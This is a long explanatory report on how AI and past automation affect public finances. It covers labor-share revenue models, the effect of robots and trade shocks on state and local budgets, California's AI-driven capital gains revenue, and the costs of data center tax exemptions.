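where g is the growth rate of GDP. ITIF's figures imply growth of about 4.5 percent a year, which gives 4.3 points. It lowered the share one whole point at a time until revenue fell, and so arrived at five.

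ITIF's growth rate of 4.5 percent, the average from 2004 to 2024, includes inflation. After inflation, the American economy grew about 2 percent a year over that period. At 2 percent growth, a two-point fall in the labor share is enough to cut real revenue. Real revenue is the better test for a government that spends most of its money on staff, because the same number of dollars will pay for fewer teachers if teachers get raises. With no growth, any fall in the labor share cuts revenue.

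ITIF also counts no tax on the income that moves from labor to capital, and including it would help ITIF's case. If the government collected 10 cents on each of those dollars, it would lose 7 cents per dollar instead of the 17 ITIF subtracts. At ITIF's growth rate, labor's share of income could then fall about ten percentage points before revenue dropped. So the federal tax base is probably sturdier than ITIF's figures suggest, provided growth holds up.

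The assumption of steady growth is harder to defend, because anything that pushed the labor share down five points in a year would also change the growth rate, and might raise it enormously. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy from 2026 to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute. By 2030 in their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the labor share has fallen from 60 to 45 percent, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the economy is growing 15 percent a year.

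*AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that total wages in this scenario are almost exactly what they would have been without AI. GDP in 2030 is 32.4 percent higher than without AI, and 45 percent of the larger economy is about as much money as 60 percent of the smaller one, so capital gets the whole gain. By ITIF's method, federal revenue would be about 13 percent higher than without AI. ITIF's conclusion therefore still holds when the labor share falls about three times as far as in the drop ITIF calls dramatic, though over several years instead of one.

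There may also be no growth. Bastani and colleagues rerun their European scenario with a fixed stock of machines, so companies can't buy more when AI makes them useful. They suggest reading this as the short run. Machines then become more expensive to rent, displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, and wages fall 9 to 10 percent. Output measured in private goods no longer grows. With zero growth, ITIF's formula implies that revenue falls as soon as the labor share does.

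The first few years will probably fall somewhere between the two, because companies can order data centers and power plants right away, but building them takes time. Less dramatic outcomes are also possible. Korinek and colleagues surveyed American adults, and the median answers fit a scenario in which AI raises GDP by 8 percent by 2030 and cuts cognitive employment by 4 percent. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

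### From nations to states

These estimates all cover countries or the EU as a whole, and we found no comparable model of a state or provincial budget. The New York City Comptroller's scenarios come closest, but even in the harshest one the labor share falls only a tenth as far as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Digital Planet's rankings estimate lost jobs and income by state, but not the effect on budgets. For now, a state has to adapt the national results.

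The European scenario that best fits an American state is one in which foreigners own the new machines. In the main scenario, residents own all the capital, so they spend the profits at home and pay tax on them. Bastani and colleagues also model a scenario in which foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds, leaving residents with about 80 percent of the total. The table shows how much the primary deficit changes in each scenario.

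| Change in deficit, points of value added | Services grow with demand | Services stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Residents own all capital | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Stock of capital is fixed | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own the new capital and pay tax where they live | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own the new capital and pay tax where it operates | +0.8 | +0.2 |

When foreigners own the new capital and pay tax in their own countries, holding public services down no longer helps. The income from the machines goes abroad, so residents' incomes grow only as fast as wages. Residents buy little more than before and want few additional public services, so both columns show the same 2.9 points. If foreign owners pay tax where the machines operate, the deficit rises much less.

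For a state, "foreign" owners include those in the other 49 states. A state's position falls between the two foreign-owner cases and seems closer to the worse one, because it can usually tax little of the profit from jobs automated within its borders. States such as California and Washington are exceptions because many of the owners live there. Bastani and colleagues assume that residents earn nothing from capital abroad, which is plainly wrong for those states.

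The 2.9 points can't be applied directly to states, which collect a much smaller share of their economies in tax than European governments do, so it is fairer to compare losses as a share of revenue. In the main European scenario, the tax base effect of 0.79 points equals about 1.8 percent of the taxes in the model. The same 4.5-point shift from labor to capital would reduce the example state's revenue by about 4 percent if it collects 2 percent of the new capital income, or by nearly 6 percent if it collects only 0.5 percent. The state's percentage loss is two to three times as large, mostly because it collects so little from capital.

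Whether growth would fill the gap depends on where it happens. If the example state's economy grew 12 percent like Europe's, its revenue would still rise by 6 to 8 percent. Public services would cost 1.5 percent more per unit, so the state could afford roughly 4 to 6 percent more of them, while its residents might want 11 percent more. If the growth happened in other states, the state would lose 4 to 6 percent of its revenue. ITIF's optimism is weakest here because it relies on national growth, which no single state can count on. If its own economy grew 2 percent, the example state's revenue would fall once the labor share dropped about two points in a year.

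Spending is also harder for a state to contain. Schools, higher education and Medicaid together take about 63 percent of general fund spending, and these are the labor-intensive services Baumol described. A state can hold school services roughly fixed for a few years by letting classes grow. This is harder with Medicaid, because people who qualify are entitled to coverage and medical costs go up whatever the legislature does. It therefore seems more realistic to assume that health services grow with demand, while fixed services are a possible assumption for schools. States also can't expect much relief from cash benefits that lag behind growth, because the main cash benefit in the United States is Social Security, and any saving on it would go to the federal government.

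A state has one advantage over the countries in the model when it automates its own offices. If it replaces a $60,000 clerk with $10,000 of software, it saves $50,000 a year and loses perhaps $3,600 in taxes on the clerk's pay and purchases. The European finding that automating public services widens the deficit depends on governments using the savings to provide more services. A legislature short of money would be more likely to keep the savings.

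## What did past automation do to state and local budgets?

The estimates so far come from models, but governments have been through automation before. Industrial robots spread through factories from the 1990s on, and economists have studied how they affected the budgets of the states and towns where factory workers lived.

### How economists isolate the effect of robots

A town may lose factory jobs to robots, imports or bad management. Comparing towns with many robots to towns with few would mix up these causes, since a struggling plant may buy robots to cut costs. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) avoided this problem with a measure of exposure, which uses the industries a place had before robots spread to predict how many robots it will get.

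A place's exposure is the sum, across industries, of each industry's share of local workers in an early year multiplied by the number of robots that industry later added per thousand of its workers. If carmakers add 25 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none, a town with 20 percent of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 5 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 1 percent has an exposure of 0.25. The calculation doesn't use data on how many robots the town's own factories bought.

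Acemoglu and Restrepo also wanted to rule out causes specific to the United States, such as worsening relations between carmakers and their unions. They therefore predicted American exposure to robots from the growth of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. They then compared employment and wages in commuting zones with high and low exposure. They counted only machines that run without an operator and that a company can reprogram for different tasks, such as welding and painting robots. This definition excludes elevators and textile looms.

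The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this cut the employment rate in the average commuting zone by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone with no exposure. The losses spread beyond factories to construction, retail and personal services, because people without jobs spend less.

Robots also benefited other places by making goods cheaper and raising shareholders' incomes across the country. After accounting for these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers cut the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Each robot reduced employment by about six jobs locally but only 3.3 nationally.

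One main weakness of the method is that anything else that hit the same industries in Europe and America at the same time would look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no unusual trend in jobs or pay in the exposed zones between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived, which is reassuring but can't rule out a later shock.

The other weakness is that most of the robots went to one industry. Car manufacturing accounted for 81 percent of new robots in the United States between 2004 and 2016, according to Altindag, El Cheikh Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*. They calculate that the data on 19 industries carry about as much information as data on two independent industries would. The method comes close to comparing places that make cars with places that don't, so the effects of anything else that happened to places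 that make cars could be mistaken for effects of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the car industry does not drive their results for the earlier period.

The effect also seems to have changed over time. Altindag and colleagues used the same method and found no fall in employment in exposed zones over 2004 to 2016 as a whole. They found losses early in the period, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had, but a positive effect on employment later.

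### Less money for schools

Spreen, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Industrial automation and local public goods* (Journal of Public Economics), found that American state and local governments with greater exposure to automation had significant declines in revenue and spending per person. The spending cuts fell mostly on elementary and secondary schools, primarily because states gave less support. Student test scores also fell.

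State aid depends on income and sales taxes, so it tends to fall when wages do. The drop is still a little surprising, because states often give poorer districts more aid, so a car town that lost jobs should have received more. One likely reason is that exposed towns tend to be in exposed states, so a state with many car towns loses revenue just as they all need help. Families may also have moved away, which would reduce aid because many states fund districts by the number of pupils. In that case the districts would also need less money, though costs rarely fall in proportion to enrollment.

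The job and wage losses allow a rough estimate of the lost revenue. At six lost jobs per robot, one more robot per thousand workers removes 0.6 percent of local jobs. Combined with the 0.77 percent fall in wages, that lowers total pay by about 1.4 percent. If this happened across the example state, with its $300 billion of wages and $22 billion of revenue, wages would fall by about $4.1 billion and revenue by $250 million, or 1.1 percent. If profits rose by as much as wages fell and the state collected 2 percent of the increase, the revenue loss would be 0.7 percent.

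That is a small loss over 14 years, since an economy growing 2 percent a year gets about a third larger in that time. In the car town with an exposure of 5, the same arithmetic gives a much larger loss, 7 percent of total pay. This may be why the damage from robots was obvious in particular places but attracted little notice in national revenue figures.

The fall in test scores is harder to interpret. Children may have learned less because their schools had less money or because their parents had lost work, and both happened in the same places. *Changing Course* (da Silva 2026), which used Texas school records and the same European comparison, found that exposure to robots also reduced high school dropout and shifted students from vocational courses toward college preparation. Boys cut back on vocational courses more than girls did, and girls took up more of the advanced courses.

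These results are compatible. Teenagers who see factory work disappearing have more reason to finish school, but the district that has to provide their teachers and courses may have less to spend.

### Imports and plant closures

Competition from Chinese factories took jobs from American industrial towns at about the same time as robots did. *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (Feler and Senses, 2017) studied how this competition affected local governments. US imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, and the effect on a place depended on what it made. Providence, Rhode Island, which made toys and costume jewelry, faced one of the largest increases in competition, while Washington, D.C. and Orlando were hardly affected.

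They compared commuting zones by their earlier mix of industries, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo did, and used Chinese exports to other rich countries to rule out American causes of the rise in imports. In places more exposed to Chinese imports, house prices and business activity fell relative to the rest of the country, and property and sales tax receipts fell too. Local governments there cut almost every major budget item. The table uses figures from the working version of the paper to show the change per person for each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker.

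| Local service | Change in spending per person (percent) |
|---|---|
| Public welfare | −7.7 |
| Public housing | −6.8 |
| Public transport | −2.4 |
| Schools | −0.9 |
| Police, fire and other public safety | no change |

Schools took a smaller percentage cut than transport but lost more than twice as many dollars, because education makes up about 45 percent of local spending and transport only 6 or 7 percent. Students in these places also stayed in school longer, as they did in Texas, and class sizes grew. Police budgets held steady while poverty and unemployment rose, and property crime went up 3.5 percent.

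Robots seem to have had a similar but slight effect. Liang, Sabia and Dave (2025), in *Robots and Crime*, found that a 10 percent increase in exposure to robots raised arrests for property crime by 0.2 to 0.3 percent and found little evidence of a change in violent crime. They estimated the additional cost of crime at about $322 million nationally.

Import competition probably hurts a town's budget more than robots do, for the same number of lost jobs. When imports close a toy factory, the town loses the wages, the profit and much of the value of the building. A company that installs robots usually keeps the plant open and produces more. The import results are therefore better evidence of how local governments react to a shortfall than of how large a shortfall automation would cause.

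Before their robot study, Wang, Spreen and Yang repeated this analysis in *A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”* (2022). The results generally held up when they changed how they built the sample. They also found that much of the spending cut fell on fixed assets such as buildings and equipment, and that governments facing more import competition had larger declines in cash and investments. Delaying such purchases and drawing on savings are sensible ways to get through a bad year, but both get harder to repeat.

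Neither study shows what happens to a local government that taxes wages directly, as Ohio's municipalities do. In a chapter of his dissertation, *Essays in Local Public Finance*, Melnik (2018) followed 595 of these municipalities after employers reported mass layoffs or plant closures. Income tax revenue fell sharply within a year. Property tax revenue also declined, while fees and money from other governments did not change significantly. Total revenue remained much lower for several years.

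Income and property tax rates fell slightly instead of rising to make up the difference, perhaps because officials feared driving out the remaining employers. The municipalities cut general administration, parks, capital projects and public safety, and used up much of their reserves to avoid deeper cuts.

A government that relies on property tax has more time to adjust. Feler and Senses cite earlier research showing that officials offset about 60 percent of a change in house prices by adjusting the effective tax rate, often by reassessing homes slowly. Melnik counted all layoffs, including those unrelated to automation, so his results show how a city that taxes wages responds to sudden job losses, but not how many losses AI would cause.

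### Why national budgets held up better

The measured effects are milder for whole countries. Hötte and colleagues studied tax revenue in 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. In the 2022 version of their paper, robots lowered total tax revenue up to 2007 and had no effect after 2008. In the 2023 version, the negative effect diminished after 2008. They conclude that worries about public budgets focus too much on the early years of a new technology.

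Hötte and colleagues found that before 2007, robots were associated with lower labor income, capital income and output. Revenue fell because the whole tax base shrank, not because income moved from wages to lightly taxed capital. This is odd for a technology that makes factories more productive. Countries with many robots may have had other troubles in those years, and 19 countries are too few to settle whether robots were the cause. The later result is also uncertain because the 2008 financial crisis hit where the two periods meet. They ran checks for both problems, but the effects of a crisis that large are difficult to remove from the data.

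Still, the timing matches what Altindag and colleagues found in the United States, where exposed places lost jobs early on and then stopped losing them. The 19 countries collected an average of 36.4 percent of GDP in taxes in 1995 and 37 percent in 2016. Any effect robots had on revenue was too small to show in that average.

These findings don't contradict the American ones, which compare places and so don't measure the national loss. Huang's comparison of commuting zones has the same limit. Suppose robots cut tax revenue in a car town by $50 million, while cheaper cars leave households elsewhere with more to spend, which raises revenue there by $40 million. Revenue nationwide falls by only $10 million, but the car town still loses $50 million.

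Estimating national losses from local ones requires further assumptions about how places affect each other. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the national job loss per robot is slightly more than half the local loss. In research on Chinese imports, local comparisons and models of the whole economy gave estimates of lost American manufacturing jobs that differed by roughly 30 percent. Koller and Stefanova (2025), in *Spatial Spillovers of Local Trade Shocks*, find that spillovers between places can account for that gap.

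If the country gains while some towns lose, the national government could send those towns money. National governments do soften local losses, partly by paying benefits to people who lose work, but there is little evidence from American budgets that aid to local governments rises when towns lose. This aid didn't change significantly after mass layoffs in Ohio, and state support for schools fell in places exposed to robots.

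Feler and Senses give three reasons why transfers only partly insure local governments. Federal and state formulas depend mostly on population and on poverty as measured in census years, so a town may wait years after a plant closes for more aid. A state that relies on one industry loses revenue when its towns do. And much of the money is earmarked, so a town can't use a highway grant to keep a clinic open.

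Federal benefits paid to individuals bring some money into a struggling town, but a town that loses jobs to robots may receive less than one that loses them to imports. Workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports moved onto disability benefits, but Altindag and colleagues found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced applications for federal disability insurance by about 8 per 100,000 working-age people. Applications fell most among workers aged 55 to 64. The researchers suggest that robots took over some of the heavy work, so older workers could stay employed.

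The disability applications avoided in one year save an estimated $3.4 billion in future disability and Medicare costs, or about $17,000 for each robot in use that year. Most estimates of the cost of automation leave out this benefit to public finances. But the saving goes to the federal government, so it doesn't offset a state's lost income tax.

### From car plants to offices

Agrawal and Fox, in *The Smarter State*, argue that AI will affect state and local finance largely through the same channels as earlier technology. That may well be right, but the size of the effects could be quite different, because AI mostly threatens office workers, who earn more and live in different places than the workers displaced by earlier automation.

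The lost income in Digital Planet's median case averages about $81,000 per job. Factory jobs that robots can do tend to pay less. Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2025) found in *Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments* that plants with robots pay less per worker than plants without them. Under the income tax in the earlier example, 6 percent on pay above $20,000, a factory worker earning $45,000 owes $1,500 a year and an office worker earning $81,000 owes $3,660. The office worker earns 1.8 times as much but pays 2.4 times as much tax, so the state loses more revenue per job and per dollar of pay when the office job is lost.

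American robots are clustered in a few places, with the most in the Midwest, and a plant is more likely to have them if others in the same area and industry do. The Century Foundation, a think tank, estimates that in Midwestern manufacturing one more robot per thousand workers cut the employment rate of some groups, mainly young people with less education, by 3.5 percentage points. Digital Planet's list of the places with the most to lose from AI looks quite different, with Washington, D.C., which Chinese imports barely affected, at the top. The places least affected by the last two waves of job losses could therefore be the worst hit by AI.

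A large city has some protection that a car town lacks, because its employers are more varied and a laid-off worker can look for another job without moving. That may not help if many of those employers use AI for the same tasks. A large city also supplies more of its state's tax revenue. Michigan or Ohio could in principle use taxes from its office districts to support a town that had lost a plant. If the office districts lose jobs, the state has to raise the money from places that were never as rich.

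In Germany, researchers cited by Altindag and colleagues found that robots caused no net loss of local employment because new jobs in business services made up for those lost in manufacturing. Business services include accounting, consulting and office support, which make up much of the work that AI does well. If AI takes those jobs, new ones would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps health care or building trades, and it is hard to predict whether they would pay as well.

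Robots also left more money in the places that bought them than AI services might. About two thirds of a robot's cost goes to specialized local firms that install, program and maintain it, according to research that Acemoglu and Restrepo cite, and those firms' workers pay tax nearby. A company that replaces its claims department with an AI service pays a provider that may have no staff in the state.

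The biggest difference is scale. One more robot per thousand workers cut the country's jobs by about 0.33 percent and wages by 0.42 percent, or total pay by about 0.75 percent, over 14 years. In Digital Planet's median case, 7.5 percent of wages are at risk within two to five years. The figures aren't quite comparable, because Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the net effect after some workers had found other jobs, while Digital Planet leaves new jobs out. But even if half of the displaced office workers quickly found work at the same pay, the loss would still be five times as large as the loss from robots, and would arrive much faster.

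Computers and office software may be a better guide to AI than robots are, and their record is more reassuring. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that information technology had no negative effect on local employment or wages. Hötte and colleagues at first found no effect on total tax revenue, but their 2023 version reports a weak negative effect throughout 1995–2016, along with higher capital income. The revenue equation predicts this pattern when income moves toward owners. But unlike earlier software, which mostly helped office workers do their jobs, AI can do some of those jobs without them.

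## What has AI done to state and local revenue so far?

AI has so far raised revenue for some governments, most of all California, whereas robots reduced it in factory towns. California's income tax collections grew at twice their historical rate over the last three fiscal years, according to *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), the November forecast from the Legislative Analyst's Office, which gives the state legislature nonpartisan advice. Investment gains and stock pay among high earners drove the growth. Since late 2022 the technology shares in the Nasdaq-100 index have risen more than 150 percent, and the broader S&P 500 has doubled.

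Few other states have as many shareholders and technology workers to tax as California, yet it faces a deficit for the fifth year in a row. About half of all states recently cut spending to balance a single year's budget.

### Where California's extra money comes from

Californians have been selling shares, and the state taxes their gains. The California Department of Finance's *Revenue Estimates* (May 2026) puts residents' realized gains at $287 billion in 2025, or 8 percent of personal income, up from $131 billion in 2023. In 30 years, gains had reached that large a share of income only during the dot-com boom, the property bubble of the mid-2000s and the pandemic surge. The 2025 total is still below the $349 billion of 2021, before the AI boom began.

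Stock pay also raises revenue, because the state taxes it as wages. Withholding grew 9.5 percent in 2024 and 8.1 percent in 2025, and the Department of Finance attributes the growth largely to stock pay at big technology companies.

California has gained from the value of AI companies but hardly at all yet from their profits. In May the department raised its revenue forecast for three fiscal years by $16.8 billion, including $13.5 billion from capital gains and $2.2 billion from stock pay. It lowered its corporation tax forecast by $1.6 billion, mainly because it expected lower taxable profits. (That figure excludes an optional tax that partnerships and similar firms pay for their owners.) Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, so the state is in effect collecting some of the tax on those future profits early.

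This kind of revenue lasts only while prices keep rising. If an engineer buys shares for $100,000 and sells them for $200,000, the state taxes a gain of $100,000. If the price then stays at $200,000 for ten years, the next owner has no gain to tax, even if the company is thriving. By contrast, the state could tax a steady wage in each of those years. The Department of Finance expected realized gains to fall 13 percent in 2026, even without a crash, because 2025 had been so unusual.

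Some of the growth is unrelated to AI. California's three biggest taxes brought in 12.4 percent more in 2024-25, partly because the state had temporarily limited business tax credits and stopped companies from deducting past losses. Those limits expire at the end of 2026. The table shows the forecasts for the three taxes from the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026).

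| Billions of dollars | Income tax | Corporation tax | Sales tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 131.3 | 41.8 | 33.6 |
| 2025-26 | 152.4 | 45.3 | 34.3 |
| 2026-27 | 146.7 | 45.1 | 35.3 |
| 2027-28 | 141.1 | 45.7 | 36.9 |
| 2028-29 | 149.6 | 47.4 | 38.2 |
| 2029-30 | 158.5 | 49.6 | 39.3 |

Income tax revenue jumps 16 percent in one year, falls for the next two, and doesn't pass its 2025-26 level until 2029-30. Sales tax revenue rises a little every year.

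### How much of it should the state count on?

Governor Gavin Newsom's January 2026 budget put California's revenue at $248.3 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office had forecast about $36 billion less the previous November, according to CapRadio's *California's budget projections rely heavily on a continued AI boom* (2026). Gabriel Petek, who heads the office, told CapRadio that there were signs of an overvalued stock market. The governor and the office disagreed mainly about whether a budget should allow for a crash that might not happen.

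Their deficit estimates were closer together because the state constitution commits part of any extra revenue, chiefly to schools. The governor's staff expected a shortfall of roughly $3 billion and the analysts $18 billion, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). In February the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that $5 billion of additional revenue would improve the budget's bottom line by only $2.5 billion.

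So far, California's revenue has exceeded even the optimistic forecasts. By the end of April, collections were $11.9 billion above the governor's January forecast. The Legislative Analyst's Office had by then raised its near-term forecast but left its forecast for 2027-28 and later years roughly unchanged. It attributed the entire near-term increase to income tax and enthusiasm for AI.

One good year doesn't settle the argument, because the analysts' forecast allows for the chance of a market crash. Suppose revenue will be $240 billion if the market holds up and $200 billion if it crashes, and the chance of a crash is one in four. The average outcome is $230 billion. A budget based on that average would be too cautious three times out of four, but it may still be right for a government that has to lay off teachers when revenue falls short.

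Past peaks in capital gains lend some support to the cautious side. The Department of Finance notes that after each of the three earlier peaks, the stock market fell at least 20 percent and gains dropped substantially, though three cases are too few to prove much. The department's May forecast, however, assumed that the market would only slow down this time.

Both offices expect that a stock market crash would reduce revenue. The Department of Finance estimated that if shares fell more than 20 percent in 2026 and stayed down, revenue through mid-2027 would be $15 billion to $20 billion below forecast, even without a recession. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) thought the dot-com bust was the better comparison and estimated a possible revenue shortfall of $100 billion, presumably over several years. In its November forecast, it modeled a market that peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes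 during 2027. Annual deficits would then exceed $30 billion, and the state's reserves and borrowing capacity would not cover them.

Even without a crash, the November forecast has a deficit of $2 billion at the end of 2027-28, growing to $15 billion a year by 2028-29, according to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026). Petek told reporters that closing a gap of that size would mean scrapping essentially every expansion of services since 2019-20, including health coverage for undocumented adults. The alternative would be a new tax bigger than the one on top earners that voters had just made permanent through Proposition 3. The budget that Newsom signed in June had relied on AI money to delay major health care cuts.

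The forecast could also be too pessimistic, since it is deliberately somewhat lower than recent collections suggest. Yu notes that the finance department's January figures could be drastically different. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI all have large workforces in California, and if they sold shares to the public, employees' stock could become taxable all at once. The Department of Finance left this out of its May forecast because nobody knew when the sales would happen or at what price. It also warned that the gain might be smaller than people expect, because private companies increasingly let staff sell shares before going public.

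### The counties with the servers

Some local governments have gained revenue by taxing the machines that AI runs on. Virginia's counties and cities tax business equipment as well as land and buildings. Data centers provide 40 percent of Loudoun County's tax revenue, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*, though this is a press figure and not one from the county's accounts.

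For example, a hypothetical county taxes equipment at 4 percent of its assessed value, which starts at half the purchase price and drops by a tenth of that price each year. If an operator installs $1 billion of servers, the county collects $20 million in the first year, then $16 million, $12 million, $8 million and $4 million, for a total of $60 million over five years. Operators replace equipment about every five years, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), though more of them are now keeping it longer.

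If operators install $1 billion of servers every year, the county collects $60 million a year. If they stop buying, the county collects $40 million the next year and $24 million the year after. An AI bust could cut this county's equipment tax by a third within a year, about as quickly as it would cut California's income tax. The tax on land and buildings would be more stable.

Residents can gain through lower tax rates. In East Wenatchee, Washington, which has a cluster of data centers, the tax rate on an example property fell from $9.82 per $1,000 of value in 2023 to $7.82 in 2025 (Washington Department of Revenue, 2025). On a house assessed at $400,000 in both years, the lower rate would save the owner $800 a year.

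### What the tax breaks cost

States could tax the same servers through sales tax, but most have chosen not to. Of the 38 states that offer data centers tax incentives, 28 considered cutting or ending them in 2026, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Many of these breaks date from before anyone expected AI to need so much equipment. When Texas created its exemption 13 years ago, lawmakers expected it to cost at most $14 million in the next two-year budget cycle. The state now projects a cost above $3 billion for 2028-29, according to Gainey's *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits* (2026).

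Virginia has the most detailed figures. Its Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, the legislature's auditor, estimated in November 2026 that a sales tax exemption saved data centers an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 through 2025. The business the exemption attracted brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for each dollar exempted, as Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reports. In 2024 the commission had estimated about 48 cents, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

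The cost is also rising fast, which the five-year average does not show. Operators reported saving $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. These figures include local sales tax, and the state did not check them.

The Virginia Department of Taxation's report is more favorable because it adds local taxes. It compares the tax exempted in fiscal 2024 and 2025 with the revenue expected over five years from each year's investments. For every dollar exempted, it estimates that the state gets back 53 cents and local governments get $1.12. The model favors the exemption because it assumes existing data center jobs would have been at risk without it. Still, the split between state and local revenue is probably about right, because the state gives up most of the sales tax while counties collect the property tax.

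Whether the state loses money depends on how many data centers would have come anyway. If an operator would have gone to Ohio without the exemption, Virginia gave up nothing by exempting its servers. Suppose a share q of the exempted purchases would have happened in Virginia regardless. The state then loses $811.5 million × q a year in sales tax and gains the $179.4 million that the break attracted, so it breaks even when

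q = 179.4 / 811.5 = 22 percent

Virginia's legislative auditor estimated in 2019 that only 10 percent of the data center investment would have come without the exemption. At that rate, Virginia gives up about $81 million a year and comes out roughly $98 million ahead. If half would have come anyway, the state is about $226 million behind. The 2019 estimate may be out of date, because AI companies now want sites so badly that a tax break could matter less to them than a power connection. The estimate also depends on other states' exemptions. Virginia's attracts business partly because a company could get a similar one in Ohio or Texas. If all the states ended theirs together, most of the data centers would still have to be built somewhere.

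Washington State's tax exemption for data centers in urban counties cost $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026 and produced 53 permanent jobs and no new data centers, according to Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026), which reports on a legislative audit. That comes to $800,000 a job. Governor Bob Ferguson has proposed ending the state's last exemption for new data centers. Ending it would raise more than $25 million a year, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (2026).

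Data centers need few people once they are running. Virginia's operators reported investing $48.6 billion in fiscal 2025 and adding 1,610 jobs, or about $30 million per job. If each new employee pays $5,000 a year in state income tax, the state collects about $8 million a year from them, compared with $1.94 billion in exempted sales tax. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts (2025) concluded that Georgia's exemption had attracted data centers, but put its fiscal return at 4 percent. It attributed 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operations jobs to the exemption.

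Other estimates are more favorable because they count construction crews and suppliers. *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years* (Scott, 2026) reports that Virginia's legislative auditor credits the exemption with 29 jobs for every $1 million of forgone tax. At that rate, $811.5 million a year in forgone tax would support about 23,500 jobs. Data center operators employed 9,395 people in fiscal 2025, so more than half of those jobs must be elsewhere, and the construction jobs last only as long as the building boom.

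The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) rejects the idea that these exemptions are subsidies. The advocacy group argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, and servers are business equipment. That is a fair point about treating industries equally. Taxing equipment also raises the price of whatever a company makes with it, which the state may then tax again. But neither point replaces the revenue a state loses when taxable wages fall. If an insurer moves $100 from a clerk's pay to servers, a state with a 5 percent income tax and a sales tax exemption for data centers loses the $5 it collected on the pay and collects nothing on the servers.

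Virginia's legislature ended its regular 2026 session without a budget because of a political fight over the exemption. The state eventually kept the exemption and added a tax on data centers' electricity use, the first such statewide tax in the country, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026).

Voters have turned against data centers. On November 3, 2026, they sided against them in nearly all of 41 ballot measures in 10 states that would restrict construction, by a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). In Virginia, the share of voters comfortable with a data center in their community fell from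 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026, according to polling cited by The Commonwealth Institute, a policy group. These were mostly local votes, so many opponents lived in places that would have received the property tax. They evidently didn't think the money was worth it, perhaps because a lower property tax bill is hard to notice when the electricity bill is going up.

### Cheaper borrowing where companies hired AI specialists

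Before the current boom, some counties gained from AI because companies there were hiring people to build it. In *The Local Effects of Artificial Intelligence Investments* (2024), Andreadis, Kalotychou and colleagues tested whether this hiring made borrowing cheaper for local governments. From millions of job advertisements posted between 2014 and 2021, they counted those in each county that listed AI skills. They then compared the counts with municipal bond yields, the interest rates that investors demand from local governments.

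Municipal bond yields were about 22 basis points lower in counties where AI hiring was one standard deviation higher. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a county borrowing $100 million would save about $220,000 a year. The effect was concentrated in bonds with long terms or low credit ratings, which are most likely to lose value if the local economy declines. Revenue in counties in the top third for AI hiring also rose over the next one to three years compared with similar counties, mostly from property tax rather than sales tax.

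A rich county may have both AI jobs and cheap borrowing without one causing the other. To deal with this, Andreadis and colleagues predicted AI hiring from the jobs each county already had, much as the robot studies predicted robot adoption from early industries. They also compared neighboring counties and looked at what happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Yields fell by 2 to 4 basis points, and fell more in counties that had hired more AI workers. None of this fully rules out that counties with many programmers did well in those years for reasons unrelated to AI, since software companies were booming in general.

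Even if the effect is real, it reflects where companies hired AI specialists, whose jobs then made up about 1 percent of postings. Insurance clerks and junior accountants, whose work AI might take over, are employed in many other counties. Investors who accepted lower interest rates from places that build AI might well demand higher rates from places where AI takes over the work. The study can't test that because its job data end in 2021.

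### Are job losses showing up yet?

If AI were already eliminating many office jobs, income tax withholding would be one of the first places to look for the effect. California has the most jobs at risk in Digital Planet's ranking, yet its withholding grew a strong 8.1 percent in 2025. Digital Planet's median case has 7.5 percent of national wages disappearing over two to five years, or 1.5 to 3.75 points a year. If AI had already taken 3 points off California's withholding growth, other factors would have had to raise withholding by about 11 percent.

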